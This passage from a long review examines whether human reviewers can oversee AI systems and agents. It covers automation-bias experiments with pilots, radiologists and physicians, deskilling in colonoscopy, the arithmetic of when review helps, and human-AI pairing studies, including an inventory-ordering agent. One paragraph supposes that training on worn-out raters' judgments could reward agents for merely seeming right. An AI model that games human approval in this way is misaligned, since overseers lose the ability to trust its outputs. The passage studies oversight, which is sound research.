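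Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data for other purposes, and that reviewers may try to improve their numbers and neglect what the numbers are meant to measure.

The paper answers three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than research on their users. These points show why adapting may be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

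The researchers agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, as other people expect. A tired reviewer may not read an explanation closely, a wrong explanation can mislead, and logs do not shorten shifts that are too long.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The researchers reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that developers often train systems on human ratings. If the raters are worn out, the training may reward agents for seeming right. This is a good reason not to treat human approval as proof that an agent is safe, but it doesn't rule out checks that rely less on human ratings.

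### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

The critics agree on much of what is wrong with relying on human reviewers but propose different remedies. Green wants institutions to do most of the checking before they adopt a system, while Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the reviewer's job so that a person can do it. The two approaches are compatible, since an agency could use planted errors to produce the evidence Green asks for. But an agency short of money would spend it on testing and public review under Green's approach, and on more reviewers with more time under Mitchell and colleagues' approach.

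Neither calls for simply removing people, and an obvious reply to both is that a reviewer who misses most errors still catches some. Green himself discusses Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect use software that scores the risk to each child. When a fault made the software show wrong scores, the staff overrode many of them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader case for people, arguing that safety specialists tend to treat differences in how people work as a fault to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would function without people's ability to adapt.

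Whether a weak reviewer helps depends partly on how the organisation responds to having one. Suppose an agency can choose between two systems. In 1,000 decisions, the better one makes 50 errors and the cheaper one makes 100. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5 correct decisions.

| | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system, no reviewer | 50 | – | 50 |
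| Better system, weak reviewer | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Cheaper system, weak reviewer | 70 | 5 | 75 |

If the agency would have bought the better system anyway, the reviewer prevents 10 errors. But if having a reviewer persuades the agency to accept the cheaper system, the result is 25 more errors than the better system would make alone. Defenders of weak review have the first comparison in mind, while Green is worried about the second. A reviewer who reversed more than 15 correct decisions would make even the better system worse.

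### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about facts. Some of it is about values, such as whether a person must answer for every refusal of treatment, and no experiment can settle that part.

The case for deferral, and much of the case for human approval, depends on people catching a system's errors when they review its work. If they usually don't, the critics are right to look for safety elsewhere. Even reviewers who catch errors can make results worse if they overturn too many correct decisions, so it also matters whether a person and a system together do better than the system alone.

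Supporters of automation have to show that a system stays as reliable in use as it was in tests, when the cases change and nobody may be monitoring it. Some organisations have already taken people out of individual decisions, and all four positions have to explain what happened to the people subject to those decisions.

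## Whether people catch the system's mistakes

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output without checking it or despite contradictory information, as when a warehouse buyer approves a needless express order. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the agent never proposes an order for brake cables and the buyer doesn't notice before they run out. Requiring approval for every order doesn't prevent this kind of omission error, because there is no order to approve.

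### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

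Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that students with a decision aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still improved their results overall. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the averages behind this table of correct responses.

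| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the rest. That is a net benefit if all events matter equally, but a net harm if the aid tends to fail on the events that matter most.

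On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain their mistakes. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough. Someone can know this and still not look at the gauges, or look at them and decide that the computer must be right, or look without taking in the reading.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a flight simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

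### Radiologists and doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

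| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made with wrong suggestions to those made with right ones, not with unaided ratings, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping people. A wrong rating is not always dangerous, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same follow-up.

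*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. In some scans the system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the marks but only 23% of the time with them. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With 30 readings per group, this is only weak evidence that enough experience removes the bias.

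Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

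The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the other three recommendations were the same for everyone, the gap on the flawed cases alone may have been closer to 28 points. Participants didn't have to read or follow the advice, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

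Errors that researchers plant may not resemble the ones a system makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied a commercial assistant's own errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The doctor could see the assistant's suggestions in some consultations, and in the rest it ran in the background.

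When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so counting every match as automation bias would greatly overstate the problem.

The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

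### A hospital trial that found no copying

One large trial with real patients seems to contradict these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two medical centres in western China. Two thirds of the patients talked to the chatbot before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report before seeing the patient. Patients who used the chatbot without staff support had consultations 28.7% shorter than patients who didn't use it.

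To check for copying, the researchers took 876 of the specialists' clinical notes and trained a program to tell whether the specialist had seen a chatbot report. The program did no better than chance, which they call "compelling evidence" that specialists were not directly adopting what the chatbot wrote.

The difference may be partly because the specialists saw real patients, whom they could question and examine, while doctors with a written case had only the text. The specialists also read the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their notes.

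Lower time pressure is an unlikely explanation, because the consultations lasted only three or four minutes and specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. There is also little reason to credit a better system, because the chatbot ran on a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

The test was probably too weak to detect copying. Suppose the chatbot's diagnosis was wrong for 5% of patients and specialists copied half of those errors. Of the 576 notes on patients who had used the chatbot, about 14 would contain a copied error. A program looking for a general difference between two sets of notes could easily miss so few. Copying a correct diagnosis would be just as hard to detect, because the specialist would probably have written the same thing anyway.

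The specialists' answers suggest that the reports did influence them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature. The trial is good evidence that the reports didn't greatly change what specialists wrote. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how many wrong diagnoses the specialists would have caught.

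### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In most of these experiments, errors were much more frequent than they would be in a good system. The flight aid failed on 12% of events, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the second set, and half the cases in Pakistan came with flawed advice. Reviewers of a more reliable system have to stay alert for much longer between errors.

The table describes a hypothetical reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day, objects to 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly objects to 5% of the correct ones.

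| System's error rate | Correct outputs between errors, on average | Errors the reviewer meets | Days with no errors | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 a day | Almost none | 67% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 a day | 37% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 every 10 days | 90% | 2% |

Suppose a system has an error rate of 0.1%, so that 10,000 outputs contain 10 errors. A reviewer objects to 9 of them but also to about 500 correct outputs. After enough mistaken objections, a sensible reviewer will demand stronger evidence before objecting and will then miss more of the real errors, even without being lazy or tired.

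People miss more of the system's mistakes when they are tired. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention may also apply to people reviewing a queue of almost entirely correct outputs. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare.

A better system can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors, although fewer errors may still get through overall. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 20 errors get through in every 10,000 decisions. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time and its reviewer catches none of the errors, 10 get through. But that reviewer would offer no protection if the system suddenly got worse.

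### What helps, and what it costs

Skitka tried several simple remedies on another 144 students in the same simulator. Some worked alone and others had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for watching the instruments. The co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid.

Training helped a little. Students who had learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students told only that they could check the aid and 3.3 for those told that they must. None of the training significantly reduced omission errors. This fits the argument Alberdi and colleagues make about computer alerts in health care, that training and new procedures don't address every cause of what looks like over-reliance.

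An organisation might also try holding reviewers accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots on airline-style flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. The lack of a significant effect is one more reason to doubt that putting a reviewer's name on a decision will make the reviewer check it.

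#### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The system might make them give their own answer first, wait for its answer, or ask to see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its software by how much staff like it may end up removing the safeguard.

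People who answer before seeing a system's suggestions may still abandon a correct answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, then could revise their diagnoses after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT. The suggestions helped less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the right disease was missing from the list, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes did worse than before.

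Every physician in that study answered before seeing the list, so the study can't show whether they would have made more mistakes if they had seen it at the start. The evidence on how much time review takes is clearer.

#### Explanations and warning lights

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also finds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

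This suggests that an explanation should make the answer easier to check, not just make it sound reasonable. When the clerk types 32 brake cables instead of 320, the agent could make the mistake obvious by showing the buyer yesterday's count beside today's. A well-written paragraph about the risk of running out would instead make the unnecessary express order look more sensible.

A warning about which answers to doubt may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians were also shown how accurate ChatGPT usually is on medical tests. For each recommendation, they saw a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models.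 This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light could help reviewers catch rare errors by showing them where to look more closely. But since the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When models are wrong for a shared reason, such as a gap in the medical literature, the light may be green even though the diagnosis is wrong. The trial tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

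People seem to change how they treat an automated aid more after they notice a failure than after a run of correct outputs. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' idea of planting known errors to keep reviewers alert, although reviewers then spend time on false problems.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

None of these remedies will help much if reviewers can no longer do the task themselves, as Bainbridge feared. The best measurements of this loss of skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can draw a box around a suspicious spot on the screen while the doctor works.

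Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using such a system, comparing colonoscopies that doctors performed without it before and after its introduction. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

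The study compares two periods but has no similar group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about blaming AI alone. The Polish researchers were surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could also produce that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good few months will probably do less well in the next few.

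A later study in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 mm or larger.

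| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the AI. Once the AI was taken away, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had many months of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in that phase.

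Timing may also matter. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even then, a hospital that uses AI every day would still have a problem, because the system could fail before its doctors had time to recover their skills.

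Other evidence suggests no loss of skill, or even a gain. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline after they began using it, though growing experience could again have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later had better results.

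All of these studies measure how well doctors work without AI. A reviewer also needs to notice what the AI misses while using it, which is a different task. In an experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on. If they were leaving parts of the picture to the software, they would be more likely to miss a polyp it had failed to mark, even one they could have found without it.

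## Whether a person and a system together beat the system alone

A reviewer who misses many of a system's errors may still be worth having, as long as they don't change too many of its correct answers to wrong ones. Researchers compare a person and a system working together with two baselines, the person alone and the system alone. They call it augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than either alone. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge can be content with augmentation, but a company that might remove its reviewer needs to know whether the pair does better than the system alone.

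### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of those errors, but also changes a share *f* of the correct decisions to wrong ones. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer leaves in place, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review lowers the error rate only if

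*e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*)

A reviewer who corrects 60% of the system's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions improves on the system alone only if the system's error rate is above 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 10,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
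| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 670 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but the system with a 2% error rate leaves few errors to correct and many correct decisions to spoil. This reviewer would gain more from spoiling fewer correct decisions than from catching more errors. Spoiling only 1% of correct decisions would lower the threshold to 1.6%, while catching 90% of errors instead of 60% would lower it only to 3.2%.

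A simpler test for yes-or-no decisions is whether more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. The shares in the table are 69%, 51% and 29%. An organisation can therefore learn a lot by following up only the decisions its reviewers changed.

Real reviewers' rates vary. When errors are rare, reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of them, which raises the threshold, but they may also intervene less, which lowers it.

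Errors also differ in cost. Suppose each error by the 2% system costs €400 and each spoiled decision costs €20. The reviewer then saves €48,000 and loses €5,880, even though the number of errors nearly doubles. Review would be worth paying for up to about €4.20 a decision.

### Two groups of doctors

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven medical studies, which give real values for *e*, *h* and *f*. In each study, doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. Two of the studies had opposite results, although their systems had similar error rates.

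| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' error rate alone | 23.7% | 21.2% |
| System's error rate alone (*e*) | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| System's errors put right (*h*) | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| System's correct answers spoiled (*f*) | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Threshold for review to help | 23.2% | 11.5% |
| Error rate together | 22.7% | 11.8% |

The knee system was more accurate than its threshold, so the doctors made its results worse. The spine system was also well above its threshold, but a person and the system working together nearly halved the error rate. The spine result comes from only 12 X-ray images, so it may not hold for other images.

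The researchers prove that if the final decision always follows the answer when person and system agree, synergy requires two things. When they disagree, decisions that side with the person must be right more often than not, and so must decisions that side with the system. The pair achieved synergy in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the system alone was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who kept their own answer when the system disagreed were usually wrong.

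Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. But their counts show that doctors in the four studies without synergy lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice, not by deferring to bad advice. In the knee study, doctors gave up a correct first answer for the system's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong first answer when the system was right 238 times. The other three studies show the same imbalance.

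The order of the steps may have contributed, since the doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the system's. Asking for a person's own view first is a standard remedy for automation bias, so there may be a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the system's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the system worked in sequence.

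### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

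On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns in experiments that used the same screen design and the same level of AI accuracy.

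| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can't spot a fake review has little basis for deciding whether the AI has spotted one. They didn't test this, but it would explain why the bird-watchers gained so much from a system less accurate than they were.

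Most of those experiments used older AI, such as image classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same three researchers returned to the question for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified, extracted the numbers and combined them, and they will keep adding new studies. The October 2026 version has 1,955 effect sizes (one for each comparison and outcome measure) from 420 papers.

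People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the pair did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about 5 points above the person alone and 3.5 points below the better of the person and the AI.

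The newer loss is larger than the 2024 figure, but this doesn't show that people have become worse partners for AI. The two confidence intervals overlap, the estimates draw on almost entirely different studies, and removing 8 outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the newer estimate to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. If a person and an AI are about equally good, luck helps determine which one scores higher in a given experiment, and the winner's score is then probably a little too high.

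More importantly, about 93% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance. An average over such different experiments says little about any one warehouse or clinic. Some features of the experiments went with better results:

- AI helped people more when it was stronger than they were.
- Pairs did better when they divided the work, for instance into separate subtasks, than when they didn't. This was the case for both augmentation and synergy.
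- Augmentation was larger when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

These findings are only leads for further experiments, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The features also overlap, so an apparent benefit of explanations might come from something else about the same studies.

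An automated review can also make mistakes that nobody notices. For example, an agent might misread an experiment's design and pass a wrong number into the average. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The samples were small, though, and models from different companies can miss the same errors. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so much of its evidence probably concerns models that newer ones have replaced. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

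### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of doctors with a language model, which dates from late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

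Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and after statistical adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 30 points) because it comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to work out how to use it as they went.

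*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial rules out a large benefit for the doctors but not a modest one. The trial also didn't test why the doctors failed to match the model. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the first of these problems. Their 70 clinicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4, which made its own assessment and could then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who gave their own view first scored 82%, compared with 75% with ordinary references. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its summary, and neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's.

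A better way of working together seems to have closed most of the gap, but the pair still did not beat the AI alone. One reason may be that the second opinion was not fully independent. When the clinician's answer came first, it appears from the transcripts to have influenced the AI's analysis, even though the AI was told to analyse the case separately.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) again found a wide gap. The trial gave complex kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Each could list up to three diagnoses. Some then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their lists.

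| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4, free use | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General medicine, GPT-4, structured use | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two rows give scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the third gives the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was on the list. In all three, the model alone did best, followed by the doctor with the model and then the doctor alone.

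In the kidney trial, as with the knee scans, people lost accuracy mostly by turning down good advice. In 178 responses the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected only 85 of them. Just one of the 69 responses that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a similar finding from 227 radiologists, who gained nothing on average from an AI system that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight.

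Many trials don't test the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease from their records. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with Google's AMIE system and 24.3% of those made without it. This is a substantial benefit, but AMIE alone might have had a higher or lower error rate than the cardiologists using it.

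*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends trials that never test the AI alone, arguing that the relevant question for medicine is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That is true as long as the rules require a doctor. But the dispute is partly about whether those rules are needed, and these trials can't help settle that.

### A game in which people improved on the agent

The clearest recent example of synergy comes from a task much like the warehouse agent's. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 people ordered stock for a clothing retailer, using real sales data from H&M. Leftover stock cost money to store, and the retailer lost sales when stock ran out.

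A formula estimated demand from past sales, set a target level of stock and recommended an order to reach it. An agent running on a language model read this recommendation, along with the product description and the date, and could follow it or choose another quantity. Each person played up to three games, with a different arrangement in each:

- The person saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order.
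- The person saw the recommendations of both the formula and the agent, read the agent's reasons, and placed the order.
- The agent placed the orders, and the person could give it written guidance every four periods.

The researchers also ran the formula and the agent on the same games without human help. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, which is unrealistic.

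| Who placed the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Agent, with occasional human guidance | 0.464 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Agent alone | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula's and the agent's advice | 0.534 |

People who had the agent's advice and made the final decision earned about 10% more than the agent alone or people with only the formula, whichever earned more. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

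#### What the agent missed

The researchers studied when people departed from the agent's recommendation. In one game, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as stock on its way, so it recommended ordering too little, and the agent did not always detect the problem. Suppose the bicycle warehouse needs 1,500 brake cables, has 200 on the shelf, and is waiting for 1,200 that the carrier has lost. The formula recommends ordering 100. A buyer who realises that the delivery isn't coming orders 1,300.

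People also reacted to sudden jumps in demand that the agent had not fully accounted for. In a game about blazers, their orders were below the agent's recommendation in summer and above it as autumn approached.

These kinds of clue also made the agent better than the formula. In a larger test without people, on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.538 and the formula scored 0.445. Where orders could go missing, the agent scored 0.385 and the formula 0.154. The people and the agent therefore had similar strengths, but they didn't always overlook the same things, so a person could catch what the agent missed.

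Occasional guidance gave people much less chance to do this. They had to wait for the next pause, put what they had noticed into words and rely on the agent to act on it. Baek and colleagues think that stronger models or better ways to pass on guidance could narrow the difference.

#### Who benefited

An average can show synergy even if no player working with the agent outscores the better of the two alone. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 alone, half the players would score 0.3 alone and the other half 0.6. If the weak players copy the agent and score 0.5, and the strong ones ignore it and score 0.6, the average is 0.55. That is higher than the agent's 0.5 and the players' own average of 0.45.

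To find out how many people did better with the agent's advice than either they or the agent would have done alone, the researchers would ideally have had each person play the same game with and without the advice, but a second attempt at a game is not a fair test. They proved that comparing a group that gets the advice with a group that doesn't still gives a minimum for this share. Suppose that for 70% of people, neither their own play nor the agent's would score above 0.5, but only 20% of people who get the advice score 0.5 or less. Then at least 50% of people must do better with the advice than either they or the agent would alone.

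By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players gained, depending on the game. The lower figures are uncertain because each group had only about 20 players per game, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between groups that small.

The average gain per person was clear in only one of the three games. In the blazer game, where the agent did well by itself, the estimated gain was slightly below zero. A simple calculation of the gains from review would predict this, and it suggests that people would add less to a better agent. The players also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They placed every order themselves, saw the result, and could use what they learned in the next period.

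### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of the medical experiments give the doctor and the system the same tidy written case. This favours the system because it leaves out the work of collecting the facts, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge of their own trial. A doctor in a clinic could learn more from the patient, so these experiments probably understate how often the pair would beat the system alone.

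Participants also tend to be new to the system and have little time to learn how it fails. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for short tasks, gained less from generative AI than other participants did. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, so researchers have hardly tested that arrangement, which may work better.

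Other features of experiments make the pair look better than it would in practice. Sessions are short, and participants know that someone is studying their answers. The systems also make frequent errors. GPT-5 missed the diagnosis in 23% of the kidney cases, and the systems in the knee and spine studies were wrong about a fifth of the time. When errors are this common, even a reviewer who makes many mistakes can help. But if a system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors can wrongly change at most about 0.6% of its correct decisions before the pair does worse than the system alone.

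Most experiments also don't measure everything an organisation cares about, such as the cost of a reviewer's time. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

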